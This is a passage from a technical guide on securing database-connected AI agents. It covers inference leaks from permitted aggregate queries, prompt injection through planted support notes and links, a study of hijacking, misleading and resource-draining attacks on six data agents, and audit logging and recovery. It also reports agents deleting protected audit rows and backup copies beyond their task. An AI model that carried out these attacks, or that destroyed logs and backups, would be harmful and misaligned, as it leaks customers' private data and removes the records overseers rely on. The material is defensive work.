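EffectMatch locks the tables it watches until the transaction ends, which could delay other queries on a busy `orders` table. It also checks that no lasting change could go unobserved, and this check raised the median time of a small PostgreSQL operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. For services outside the database, EffectMatch can often only detect a wrong result afterwards and stop the next step.

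The shop can build a simpler version for its test orders. A person approves a list of 40, and the operator's code saves it in a table that the agent cannot change:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders o USING approved_deletions a
WHERE o.id = a.order_id
  AND o.customer_id = a.customer_id
  AND o.total_cents = a.total_cents;
-- COMMIT if the database reports 40 rows, otherwise ROLLBACK
```

If an order's customer or total has changed since the approval, the statement no longer matches that order, so the row count is lower than expected and the code rolls everything back. The code misses other changes, such as a new status, unless the statement compares those columns too. This version also does not detect changes that triggers make to other tables.

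Both versions depend on where the list of approved changes comes from. Zhang and colleagues insist that the agent must not derive the list from its own call, because the comparison would then only confirm the agent's mistake. In the shop example, a developer who knows which three accounts are fake should check the 40 orders against those accounts.

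## Preventing leaks through queries that are each permitted

Suppose the shop adds a `staff` table and lets managers ask the reporting agent for average salaries, but not for any one person's salary. The warehouse team has ten members, and only one of them joined in 2026. A manager asks for two averages:

```sql
SELECT avg(salary) FROM staff WHERE team = 'warehouse';
-- 52,000

SELECT avg(salary) FROM staff
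WHERE team = 'warehouse' AND start_year < 2026;
-- 50,000
```

The ten salaries add up to 520,000 and the other nine to 450,000, so the newcomer earns 70,000.

Permissions do not prevent this, because the agent's role must be able to read the salary column to compute any average. Row-level security doesn't help either, since the averages need every row. A syntax-tree check that accepts only averages would pass both queries, and so would a careful human reviewer who saw them one at a time. The leak happens in the subtraction, which the manager can do on paper. Lu, Li and colleagues note in *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* that traditional access control cannot guard against users who combine the answers to past queries.

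SafeNLIDB trains a model to recognise sequences of permitted queries that together leak data, but the model still misclassifies many of them. Researchers have worked since the 1970s on ways to prevent such leaks without relying on a model to detect them.

### Minimum group sizes

The simplest method is to refuse questions about small groups. In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, analysed a rule that answers a query only if

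k ≤ |C| ≤ n − k,

where |C| is the number of people who match the query's condition, n is the number of people in the database and k is the minimum. Without the upper limit, someone could ask for the total of everyone and then the total of everyone except one person. If the shop has 40 employees and k is 5, the two warehouse queries cover ten and nine people, and both pass.

Denning and colleagues illustrate the problem with 12 university employees and k = 2. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so the rule blocks a direct query for her salary. But it allows a query for the total salary of the five women, which is $90,000, and another for the total of the four who are not computer science professors, which is $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

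The same trick works without a new pair of groups for each victim. A "general tracker" is any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. If a group C is too small for a direct answer, its total q(C) is

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − [q(T) + q(not T)].

The first two terms count the members of C twice and everyone else once. The bracket counts everyone once, so subtracting it leaves only C. With the men as T, Dodd's salary in thousands is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15. Every group in the calculation is large enough to satisfy the rule.

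Almost all databases have a general tracker, and finding one is usually easy. The operator can rule out general trackers by setting k above n/4. For the shop, that means a minimum of 11, which blocks every question about the warehouse team. Denning and colleagues warn that even a database without a general tracker isn't guaranteed to be secure.

The analysis assumes that nobody changes the data during the attack. In a live shop, changes to the data create further opportunities for leaks, which can happen without anyone planning an attack. If an agent reports the warehouse team's average salary every month, anyone who knows the team's size can work out a newcomer's salary from the averages before and after they join, provided nobody else's pay changed.

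### Query auditing

A query auditor checks each question against the answers already given. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, distinguishes offline auditing, which looks for breaches afterwards, from online auditing, which decides before each answer. If the group sizes are known, each average gives the auditor a linear equation:

x₁ + … + x₉ + x₁₀ = 520,000
x₁ + … + x₉ = 450,000

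The auditor refuses a query if the answer would let someone calculate any single salary. Here it answers the first query and refuses the second.

It also has to take into account which values are possible. Suppose w, x, y and z are 1 for customers who have disputed a payment and 0 for the others, and someone has obtained three counts:

x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

Because each variable must be 0 or 1, these equations have only one solution, in which w and z have disputed a payment and x and y have not. An auditor that allowed the variables to be any numbers would find many solutions, so it would answer all three questions and reveal which of the four customers had disputed a payment.

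Even a refusal can reveal data. Suppose a user learns that three employees earn 150,000 in total and then asks for the highest of the three salaries. If it is above 50,000, the auditor can answer, because the user still won't know who earns it. If it is exactly 50,000, all three must earn the same, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows how the auditor works can deduce all three salaries from the refusal. Kenthapadi found in *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* that earlier work had overlooked this problem and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

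Kenthapadi's solution, simulatable auditing, bases each decision only on the questions asked so far and the answers already given. The user could make the same decision without seeing the data, so a refusal reveals nothing new. But this auditor must refuse to give the highest salary even when it is 80,000, because the known total is also consistent with three equal salaries. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes a method that also avoids leaks through refusals and handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

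Auditing keeps the answers exact but refuses some questions. According to *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018), the main problems with auditing are the computation needed to track past queries and the possibility that users collude. If the shop keeps a separate history for each manager, two managers can ask one question each and combine the answers. If it keeps a single history, one manager's harmless question in January may block another's in June.

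Agents make query auditing harder. An agent may run ten queries to answer one question, and the auditor has to count them all because the model can repeat any result it has seen. A long session therefore uses up permitted answers on queries the user didn't ask for. After a refusal, the agent may rephrase the query and try again, which gives an attacker more refusals to learn from. Agents also write joins and text searches, which are much harder to audit than sums and maximums.

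### Differential privacy

Differential privacy takes a different approach, adding random noise to answers so that they depend very little on any one person. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a 2006 paper, define it for a procedure M that answers questions about a database. M is ε-differentially private if

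Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

for all databases x and x′ that differ by one person's data and for every set S of possible outputs. With ε = 0.1, including someone's data can make an output at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1, the factor is 2.72.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever the attacker already knows, but it does not cover conclusions about people in general. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, a known smoker. Anyone who knows she smokes can infer from a study linking smoking to lung disease that she is at higher risk, but they could infer the same if the study had not included her data.

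The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person's data can change the true answer. A standard method draws the noise y from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to

exp(−ε|y| / Δ).

The noise has an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the result and ε is the privacy parameter. One person can change the number of customers who cancelled an order by at most 1, so with ε = 1 the published count is off by about 1 on average. The number of cancelled orders needs more noise because a single customer may have cancelled twenty.

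For salaries, suppose the shop caps each value at 100,000, which makes Δ = 100,000 for a total. With ε = 1, the two warehouse totals each contain noise with an average size of 100,000. A manager who subtracts them gets 70,000 plus an error that averages 150,000, which is useless. Unfortunately, the honest answer suffers too:

| Size of the group | Average error in the average salary |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 |
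| 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

A company with thousands of employees could accept this, but the shop has only 40 and would do better to give the agent no access to salary data.

The noise in each answer protects against only a limited number of questions. If two answers have privacy losses of ε₁ and ε₂, their probability ratios multiply, and the combined loss can be as high as ε₁ + ε₂. The operator therefore sets a total privacy budget and subtracts each answer's ε from it. If m counts share a budget of 1 equally, each gets ε = 1/m and has an average error of m. A manager who asks for one count of cancellations gets a number that is off by about 1, but an agent that runs 50 count queries to report on cancellations gets numbers that are each off by about 50. Once the budget is used up, the system must stop answering or give up the privacy guarantee.

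An agent can also waste the budget by mistaking noise for an error. Two noisy counts that should agree will usually differ slightly, and the agent may run more queries to find out why. The operator can store each noisy answer and return it for an identical query without using more of the budget, but agents often phrase the same query differently. The prompt should at least explain that the results contain noise.

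Adding noise without a budget is risky. Dwork and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if users can ask unlimited counting questions and the noise is well below the square root of the number of records, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire database. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes such an attack on Diffix, a query system that adds noise and hides low counts. In related simulations, a personal laptop did each calculation in under four seconds. An agent could send the many queries such an attack needs without the tedium a person might feel.

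NIST, the US standards agency, considers differential privacy relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt. A vendor may promise, for example, that its software makes re-identification impossible. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers assess such promises. An operator should ask what ε is, whether the guarantee protects all of a customer's data or only one order, and whether all users share one privacy budget. The system must also add the noise before the result reaches the agent, because a model that has seen the exact number may repeat it.

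### Rows that leave through the model

Differential privacy works only for statistics. To tell a customer where order 42 is, the agent needs the actual row, which then stays in the model's context along with everything else the agent has read. Later outputs can include any of this data.

Data leaks most directly through the agent's answer. An agent that has read several customers' support notes may mention one customer's illness to another. An answer can also send data to someone outside the conversation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes chatbot replies that include private data in a link's address, so that clicking the link sends the data to the attacker. An image address can do the same without a click, because the chat window requests the image automatically.

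Data can also leak through a tool call, such as an email or a web search, or through a database write. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent copied private records into a support field that the attacker could read.

In all these cases, the database's log shows an ordinary, permitted SELECT but not what the model did with the result. A filter on the agent's output can catch a plain email address but may miss the same address in another form. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* mentions data hidden in invisible characters.

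The operator can close some of these routes by blocking external images and links in answers, removing unneeded tools, and starting every customer's conversation with an empty context. Least privilege helps most because the model can't repeat data it never received.

### Writing the program before reading the data

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete program before anyone retrieves untrusted data, and ordinary software then runs it. If the manager asks what customers complained about in November, the program might be:

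```python
notes = query("SELECT id, body FROM support_notes "
              "WHERE created_at >= '2026-11-01' "
              "AND created_at < '2026-12-01'")
topics = [label(n.body, ["delivery", "refund", "other"])
          for n in notes]
show(count_each(topics))
```

The function `label` sends one note at a time to a second model that has no tools, and it accepts only one of the three listed words as a reply. The model that wrote the program never receives the notes. The program contains no query that reads `customers`, and an instruction that a customer plants in a note cannot add one. At worst, the note gets the wrong label, which makes one count too low by one and another too high by one.

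The protection is weaker if the second model writes free text, such as a single summary of all the notes for the manager. A planted note still can't trigger a new query, but it can distort the summary or add a misleading link, so the program should not give the second model private data it doesn't need.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* applies a stricter version to SQL agents, in which generated code processes the query results and no language model reads them. The agent can still write a query, analyse the results and draw a chart. The main drawback is that the agent loses the feedback that let it correct its count of zero cancelled orders. The shop can prevent that error by listing the permitted status values in the prompt, which is safe because customers can't write to that column.

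The pattern does not protect against the person who makes the request. A manager who wants the newcomer's salary can ask for a program that computes both averages and subtracts them. The generated code also needs to run in a sandbox that allows only the necessary connections, because otherwise it could send the query results to an outside server. Even with a sandbox, private data can appear in a chart or table the program is supposed to produce.

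### Attacks on six data agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested four open-source data agents and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. They defined 14 attack techniques and used a language model to write 25 payloads for each technique, with five variants for each of five databases, giving 350 payloads. BigQuery's agent runs only SQL, so they tested it on 275 of these. They also ran all 350 against the open-source agent DB-GPT with three additional models, for a total of 3,075 tests.

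The attacks had three goals. Hijacking makes the agent do something unauthorised or release protected data, and any such effect counted as a success. Misleading uses planted evidence to make the agent report a wrong number, and it succeeded if that number was within 10% of the attacker's target. Draining makes the agent use more than five times the tokens or time of a normal task.

The table shows the average of the published success rates for each group of techniques. It lists leaks through combined queries separately from other hijacking, such as planted code and forged claims of permission.

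| Agent and model | Leaks through combined queries | Other hijacking | Misleading | Draining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 40% | 31% | 34% |
| DB-GPT, GPT-5.2 | 18% | 23% | 17% | 11% |
| DB-GPT, Gemini-3-flash-preview | 18% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| DB-GPT, Sonnet-4.6 | 12% | 26% | 21% | 11% |
| Databricks Genie Code | 2% | 0% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery agent | 12% | 16% | 60% | 9% |

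No model blocked every technique. DeepSeek-V3.2 did clearly worse than the other three models in DB-GPT. The differences between those three are small, and the leak figures come from only 50 attempts per row, so they don't show which model is safest.

In the leak attacks, the attacker either asked a series of permitted questions and combined the answers, or stated an overall goal in a single request and left the agent to plan the queries and combine the results. With GPT-5.2, Gemini and Sonnet, the step-by-step attacks succeeded in 19 of 75 attempts and the single requests in 5 of 75. A likely reason is that a model can detect a suspicious goal when it is stated openly, but not when it is spread over several ordinary questions. If so, better refusals would do little to stop the salary attack, which needs only two harmless-looking averages.

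Databricks' agent resisted hijacking best. Only one of 150 attempts succeeded, by leaking data through combined queries. The agent often cited a security or product policy when it refused, and Wang and colleagues recommend keeping such instructions in the context throughout a session. This is sensible, but Databricks' permission system also limited the data the agent could reach. The tests did not separate the effects of the two, so the instructions may explain only part of the agent's resistance.

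The Databricks agent did much worse against attacks that require no forbidden action. When a planted document contradicted the database or a genuine policy document, the agent adopted the attacker's version in 80% of attempts. In the shop, an uploaded file that redefines revenue could inflate the revenue figure in a manager's report without giving anyone access to extra rows. Attempts to draw the agent into endless or pointless searches succeeded 76% to 80% of the time.

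The draining results for the commercial products are less certain than the others. Wang and colleagues could not obtain token counts or running times from either product, so it is unclear how they applied their threshold. They also describe both products as vulnerable to most draining techniques, although only 7 of 75 attempts succeeded on BigQuery.

In one test, the open-source agent LAMBDA joined two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a matching condition. It had no way to cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes. A database time-out would have ended that query, but an agent can also drain resources through many queries that each finish quickly. For example, an agent asked to compute a defect rate in both SQL and Python may get 0 from SQL, which drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers, and 0.037 from Python. It can then run query after query to explain the difference.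 Besides capping the number of queries, the operator should limit the tokens and minutes per request.

An agent can have a low attack success rate without being secure. The open-source agent DataInterpreter blocked 76% of hijacking attempts, mostly because it often failed to connect to the database. Yet 9.3% of attempts reached the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace, the highest share among the four open-source agents. DB-GPT ran its code in an isolated container, and no attack got out of it.

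These percentages don't measure the chance that a real attack will succeed, because Wang and colleagues fixed all the payloads before the tests, whereas a real attacker could learn from each failure and try again. They recommend tracking everything an agent has released during a session instead of judging each query separately, but they did not test this. In the shop, the record would have to cover all of a person's sessions, because a manager could otherwise ask for the first average today and the second tomorrow. If the agent uses a shared service account, the operator's own code would have to keep that record.

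## Audit logs and recovery

Suppose the maintenance agent's faulty DELETE gets past every check. At 14:10 on 3 December it removes all one million orders, and a trigger removes 150,000 support notes with them. At 15:00 a manager notices that the order page is empty. The operator has to find out what happened and restore the data.

### What a useful audit record contains

| Item | For this DELETE | Where it comes from |
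|---|---|---|
| Statement, with its values | `DELETE FROM orders WHERE ...` | pgAudit |
| Rows affected | 1,000,000 | pgAudit, if switched on |
| Database account and time | `shop_maintenance`, 14:10:03 | PostgreSQL's log prefix |
| Person the agent acted for | The manager | The operator's code |
| Agent session | The request, the rows read and the model's replies | The operator's code |
| Approval | For "about 40" orders | The operator's code |

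pgAudit is an open-source extension that adds audit entries to PostgreSQL's ordinary log. PostgreSQL can log every statement without it, but only as the client sent it. If a block of code assembles the name `important_table` from two pieces and creates the table, a search of the ordinary log for that name finds nothing. pgAudit adds a second entry with the complete CREATE TABLE statement. The shop needs this detail because its trigger deletes support notes with a statement that the agent never sent.

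Installing pgAudit is not enough, since by default it logs no statements. A superuser has to choose what to log for each role:

```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_maintenance SET pgaudit.log = 'all';
ALTER ROLE shop_maintenance SET pgaudit.log_rows = on;
ALTER ROLE shop_maintenance SET pgaudit.log_parameter = on;
```

Without the last setting, the log would show that the agent ran `ship_order` with `WHERE id = $1`, but not which order it shipped. pgAudit can also log only selected tables, but that mode does not log TRUNCATE.

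Even with these settings, pgAudit doesn't save the rows a SELECT returned or the values an UPDATE overwrote. It skips statements sent after an error in a transaction, though PostgreSQL's ordinary log records them as errors. The operator should keep that log too, because a series of refused statements may show an agent looking for a way around a restriction. According to pgAudit's *Caveats*, a crash or a full log disk can leave a committed change without an entry, and the audit log may include statements that the database later rolled back.

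pgAudit covers only SQL. In AlloyDB, as Google Cloud's *About pgAudit* explains, a separate cloud log records administrative operations on the database server. An operator investigating a loss like those at DataTalks.Club or PocketOS would need the hosting company's log.

PostgreSQL can't log the person, session or approval behind a query unless the operator's code sends that information. The query tool can start each statement with a comment such as `/* request 8841 */` and store these details under that number in its own log. The agent could copy another request's number into its SQL, so anyone matching the logs should use only the first comment, which the tool adds.

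The session record has to include the model's replies. Zhang warns that an investigator can't reconstruct them by running the model again, and cites a report of one prompt that produced 80 different replies in 1,000 runs.

### Why a shared account spoils the log

If the website, the nightly report and the agent all log in as `shop_app`, nearly every log entry, including the one for 14:10, has `shop_app` as the user. The process number identifies only a connection, which a connection pool may reuse for many people's requests. The operator might recognise the agent by its style of SQL or its computer's network address, but could not tell which of three employees asked for the deletion.

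The agent has to log in with its own role, or with the identity of the person asking, as in Microsoft's design. If it logs in as `shop_app` and then switches to its own role with SET ROLE, the log prefix still shows `shop_app`, and pgAudit keeps the settings of that login.

### Keeping the log where the agent cannot write

Zhang notes that agents can be induced to delete their own traces and recommends append-only, tamper-evident records outside the agent's write path. An audit table beside the live data does not meet this standard. When Kaya and colleagues asked agents to free disk space, the agents removed protected rows from such a table in 53 trials.

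pgAudit writes to the server's log files, which an ordinary database role can't edit. A superuser can switch the logging off, and pgAudit cannot reliably audit superusers at all. The operator should send each entry to another machine as it arrives, through an account that can add entries but not change them. To make tampering visible, that machine can store with each entry a hash computed from the entry and the previous hash. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recompute every later hash, and the last one will no longer match a copy kept elsewhere.

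Read access to the log needs to be restricted too, because if the agent searches for a customer by email address, the log will contain that address. Zhang also points out that keeping a complete history can conflict with a legal duty to erase someone's data, and suggests recording the erasure.

### What an audit can and cannot do

An audit log can show who ran the DELETE and what the agent had read beforehand, but only after the orders have been deleted. An automatic alert for any agent statement that affects more than 1,000 rows would notify the operator within seconds instead of after 50 minutes. The database would probably have committed the deletion already, but the operator would have fewer later changes to reconcile during recovery.

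A leak is worse because data can't be taken back once someone has read it. If the agent sends customers' addresses to an outsider, pgAudit's entry contains the query and the number of rows, but not the addresses. The operator can identify the affected customers by restoring a copy of the database as it was at that moment and running the same query on it. The shop can then warn those customers and replace any exposed passwords.

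### Recovering the orders

The shop made a backup at 02:00. Restoring only that backup would lose every change to the orders since then. If the shop receives 24 orders an hour, it would lose 292 orders from before the DELETE and 20 from the 50 minutes after it.

Point-in-time recovery closes most of this gap by also replaying the logged changes from before the DELETE. PostgreSQL can do this if it has been copying its change log to an archive. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes the steps. The main settings are:

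```
restore_command = 'cp /mnt/archive/%f %p'
recovery_target_time = '2026-12-03 14:10:03+00'
```

If an agent deletes data from a PostgreSQL database, an administrator can recover it by restoring an earlier backup and replaying the write-ahead log up to a time just before the deletion committed. The time to stop at is in the audit log. pgAudit writes its entry before the transaction commits, so if the entry for the deletion is stamped 14:10:03, stopping the replay at that time leaves out the deletion.

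PostgreSQL can only restore all databases on the server together, not a single table. Recovering on top of the live server would therefore undo 50 minutes of work everywhere, including the 20 new orders. It is safer to proceed as follows:

1. Block the agent's login and leave the live server's files untouched.
2. Restore the 02:00 backup on a separate server and replay the log to 14:10:03.
3. Check that the orders and support notes are there.
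4. Copy them to the live server as `recovered_orders` and `recovered_notes`.
5. Switch off triggers that would send a million confirmation emails, and insert the missing rows.

For the orders, the last step might be:

```sql
INSERT INTO orders
SELECT * FROM recovered_orders r
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders o WHERE o.id = r.id);
```

This keeps the 20 new orders, but other legitimate changes made after 14:10 can still conflict with the recovered orders. Suppose an employee deleted customer 7's account at 14:30. PostgreSQL would normally have blocked the deletion because customer 7 had orders, but those orders were missing at 14:30. The INSERT now fails because some of the recovered orders refer to a missing customer, and someone has to decide whether to restore the customer or leave those orders out.

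Changes that never reached the database are harder to find. If a parcel for order 42 left the warehouse at 14:20, while the order was missing from the database, `ship_order` changed zero rows. The recovered order still has the status `paid`, so the warehouse may send a second parcel. The operator has to compare the recovered orders with the courier's records.

MySQL's binary log, which records changes to the database, lets an operator undo a destructive statement without losing later changes. In an example from MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Event Positions*, a DROP TABLE lies between positions 232 and 355 in the log. The operator restores the backup, replays the log up to position 232, and resumes from position 355, skipping only the DROP. MySQL recommends selecting changes by position because selecting them by time is more likely to miss some.

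Skipping the bad statement does not correct what other programs did because of it. If a report ran at 14:30 and saved the day's revenue as zero, the replay normally saves that zero again, since MySQL by default logs the changed rows rather than the calculation that produced them.

| Method | New orders lost | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| Backup alone, over the live database | 312 | Re-enter 13 hours of changes |
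| Point-in-time recovery, over the live database | 20 | Re-enter 50 minutes of changes |
| Point-in-time recovery on a separate server, then copying rows back | 0 | Resolve conflicts with later changes |
| MySQL replay that skips the DELETE | 0 | Correct results based on the empty table |

A bad UPDATE is harder to repair than a DELETE because the rows still exist and people may have changed them since. If they have, the operator needs the three-way comparison that Chronos uses for merges, applied to the recovered value, the agent's value and the current value.

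If nobody knows exactly when the damage began, the operator may need several attempts to restore the database to the right moment. PostgreSQL starts a new "timeline" after each recovery, which keeps the new log from overwriting the old one, so an operator who stopped too early or too late can try again. The operator's code can also create a named restore point just before a risky job, so that nobody has to search for the right time later.

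### What each system can undo by default

Point-in-time recovery requires preparation. PostgreSQL archives its log only if the operator has turned archiving on, and recovery can't start from a plain SQL dump made with `pg_dump`. According to MySQL's *Point-in-Time Recovery Using Binary Log*, MySQL 9.7 keeps its binary log by default, but the operator normally still needs a backup to start from. MySQL also stores the log in the data directory by default, so deleting that disk removes both the data and the log.

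Some other systems keep deleted data for a while without any preparation:

| System | After DROP TABLE | After TRUNCATE | After deleting or changing rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | Snapshot, with no expiry | Snapshot, with no expiry | No undo |
| ClickHouse on the operator's own server | 8 minutes to restore | No documented undo | No undo |
| ClickHouse Cloud, Shared database | 8 hours to restore | No documented undo | No undo |
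| PostgreSQL and MySQL, once committed | No undo | No undo | No undo |

Cassandra is a database that spreads data over many servers. The Apache Cassandra project strongly advises operators to leave automatic snapshots on. Its *Backups* page explains that a snapshot consists of hard links, which are additional names for the same files. Cassandra never changes these files after writing them, so the old data remain until every name is deleted. Snapshots matter because Cassandra's permission to change rows also allows TRUNCATE, as Kaya and colleagues point out.

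The snapshots are stored in the table's own directory, so they are lost if the disk is lost. They also take up disk space, so truncating a table frees little of it. If an agent truncates a table to free space and has command-line access, it may then run `nodetool clearsnapshot` and delete the only copy.

ClickHouse, a database for analytics, has an UNDROP TABLE command that restores a dropped table within a limited time. The limit is eight minutes on an ordinary server, so if an agent dropped the shop's analytics table at 14:10, the operator would have until 14:18 to restore it. On a Shared database in ClickHouse Cloud, the operator could still restore the table if a manager noticed the loss at 15:00. Kaya and colleagues add that a DROP with the SYNC option removes the table immediately.

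A default backup can reproduce a mistaken deletion. When Kaya and colleagues ran FLUSHALL, which empties every database in the in-memory store Valkey, the store immediately wrote an empty snapshot file.

None of these defaults would have saved the shop's orders, because the agent deleted rows and left the table in place.

### Checking that recovery will work

The operator should regularly run a restore drill, a practice recovery on a spare server. A good drill tests the archived log as well as the backup. For example, the operator adds a marker row at 11:00, deletes it at 11:05 and restores the database to its state at 11:03. If the marker is missing, either the archive has a gap or the recovery stopped at the wrong time.

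The drill also shows how long a recovery takes. At hypothetical speeds of 200 megabytes per second for copying and 50 for log replay, copying back a 500-gigabyte backup takes about 42 minutes and replaying 60 gigabytes of log takes another 20. A real drill may be much slower.

PostgreSQL normally archives its log in 16-megabyte files, and only when each file is full, so during quiet periods a small shop's latest orders may exist only on the live server. PostgreSQL's documentation recommends forcing a new file every minute or so. Recovery requires a backup that finished before the mistake and an unbroken log from that backup onwards, so the operator also has to keep backups for longer than mistakes are likely to go unnoticed.

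Backups need separate credentials so that neither the agent nor the live server's administrator account can delete them. Kaya and colleagues advise against keeping a copy beside the live tables, because their agents often deleted it there. Read access also needs to be restricted, because the archived log contains practically everything in the database. An agent that can open the log can read the email addresses that its database role hides.

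Delayed deletion gives the operator more time. The shop can do for orders what Railway now does for volumes. Instead of the right to delete, the agent gets the right to fill in a new column:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = now()
WHERE id IN (1041, 1042, 1057);
```

In an online store's database, for example, the agent can delete an order by entering a date in a "deleted" column instead of removing the row. The website ignores orders with a date in that column, and a separate account removes them after a week. Until then, the operator can undo the deletion by clearing the date. This does not help if the agent overwrites an order's total, and any query that doesn't exclude the marked orders will count them as real.

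After any recovery, the operator should compare the restored copy with the live database instead of relying on the agent's account of what it changed. Row counts for every table show where to look, and the EXCEPT queries used for reviewing repairs list the individual differences. The comparison should also cover accounts and permissions. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, a superuser created by mistake remained after a MySQL restore because the backup contained only the application's databases, while PostgreSQL's point-in-time recovery removed the superuser.

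## How the controls compare when agents make the same mistakes

Permissions, denylists and backups are hard to compare as ways to protect data unless they are tested against the same mistakes. Kaya and colleagues ran the same tests on all three in autumn 2026. They registered their hypotheses on 8 October, before collecting any data, and ran two experiments on a synthetic shop with a live copy and a staging copy. In one experiment, a script applied 22 prepared mistakes to four databases, with no model involved. In the other, small language models carried out everyday requests on nine database systems, in 9,468 trials.

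Both experiments measured damage the same way. Every 50th row of the live data was protected, marked as under legal hold. A program compared the shop's data before and after each run and counted a loss if a protected row had disappeared or changed when the task did not require it. The score did not depend on the agent's own account of its work.

### Scripted mistakes

Kaya and colleagues ran each prepared mistake with the login from the vendor's quickstart guide, then again with controls in place. The mistakes included dropped tables, deletions and updates that affected far too many rows, schema changes, and a clean-up meant for staging that ran on the live data. The databases were PostgreSQL, MySQL, the closely related MariaDB, and SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file.

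The least-privilege account could read, add, change and delete rows, but not truncate, drop or alter tables. The denylist cleaned up comments and spacing in each statement before checking it. SQLite has no accounts, so this comparison covers only the other three databases. On those databases, protected rows were permanently lost under the quickstart login in 53 cases, where each case is one mistake on one database. The table shows how many of these cases each control prevented.

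| Mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Denylist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Mass deletion | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Schema change | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Dropping a table from an administrator's account | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Staging clean-up run on live data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Statement written to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
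| Dropping a table in a transaction, then rolling back | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 29 | 38 | 41 |

The totals do not show that a denylist is the better control, because they depend on how many mistakes of each kind the library contained. The same people also wrote the denylist and the mistakes in the same week. One denylist rule blocks an UPDATE without a WHERE clause, and both mass updates in the library had no WHERE clause. A simpler denylist prevented 29 cases, the same number as least privilege.

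Least privilege had an advantage on schema changes by definition, because the account could not make them. The denylist missed a statement that narrowed a column's data type. Such a statement can destroy data without containing any word that sounds destructive.

Twelve cases got past the two controls combined: six mass deletions, three staging clean-ups run on the wrong copy, and three evasions. The account had permission to run all of these statements. The clean-ups are especially hard to filter out because the same statements would be correct in staging. A separate login for each copy of the shop would have prevented this mistake, but none of the tested arrangements used one.

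Backups undid all 53 losses, and another 15 on SQLite. Each backup followed the vendor's minimum instructions, with a log of later changes where the database offered one. The result confirms that these instructions work, but the test was easy because the script made each backup just after filling the shop with data, and no customer placed an order between the backup and the mistake.

Without a backup, the choice between these four databases made almost no difference. Of 21 mistakes that applied to at least two of them, only one had different results. Rolling back a transaction that had dropped a table restored the table in PostgreSQL and SQLite, but not in MySQL or MariaDB.

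### What live agents lost

For the second experiment, Kaya and colleagues added systems that work quite differently from the shop's PostgreSQL database, including Cassandra, ClickHouse, Valkey, MongoDB, the message store Kafka and the search engine OpenSearch. The four main models had between 8 and 12 billion parameters, and all ran on a single laptop.

There were twelve core tasks. Four were harmless, such as marking order 42 as shipped. The other eight contained a hazard that the request did not mention. In one, the disk was 95% full and the user wanted space freed at once. In another, the user wanted a summary of recent support notes, one of which contained a planted instruction. Each model received every task in three wordings and attempted each wording three times, which gives

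12 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432

trials per system and type of account.

These trials compared only the quickstart login with the least-privilege account. They included no denylist or prepared backup, so they don't show how those controls perform with a live agent. The table gives the share of trials with permanent losses.

| System | Any protected rows: quickstart login | Any protected rows: least privilege | Original rows: quickstart login | Original rows: least privilege |
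|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | – | 6.2% | – |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

The two measures differ because the registered measure also counts protected rows in `orders_backup`, a full copy of `orders` stored beside it in the live shop. With the quickstart login, 392 trials ended in a permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent destroyed only rows in the copy.

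In 154 of those 215 trials, the user had listed the five tables that the application uses and asked the agent to tidy up the live shop by removing anything else. The copy was not on the list, so deleting it was exactly what the user had requested. The other 61 trials came from the disk-space task, where the copy was easy to delete. Losing a backup copy matters if the operator relies on it, but the shop still had all its orders after these trials.

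On PostgreSQL, least privilege did not reduce losses of original rows, with 21 losses in 432 trials under each account. By the registered measure, it appeared to prevent more than half of the losses. The restricted account protected the copy because it could not drop tables, but the real orders were as exposed as before.

### Why least privilege helped on Valkey but not on PostgreSQL

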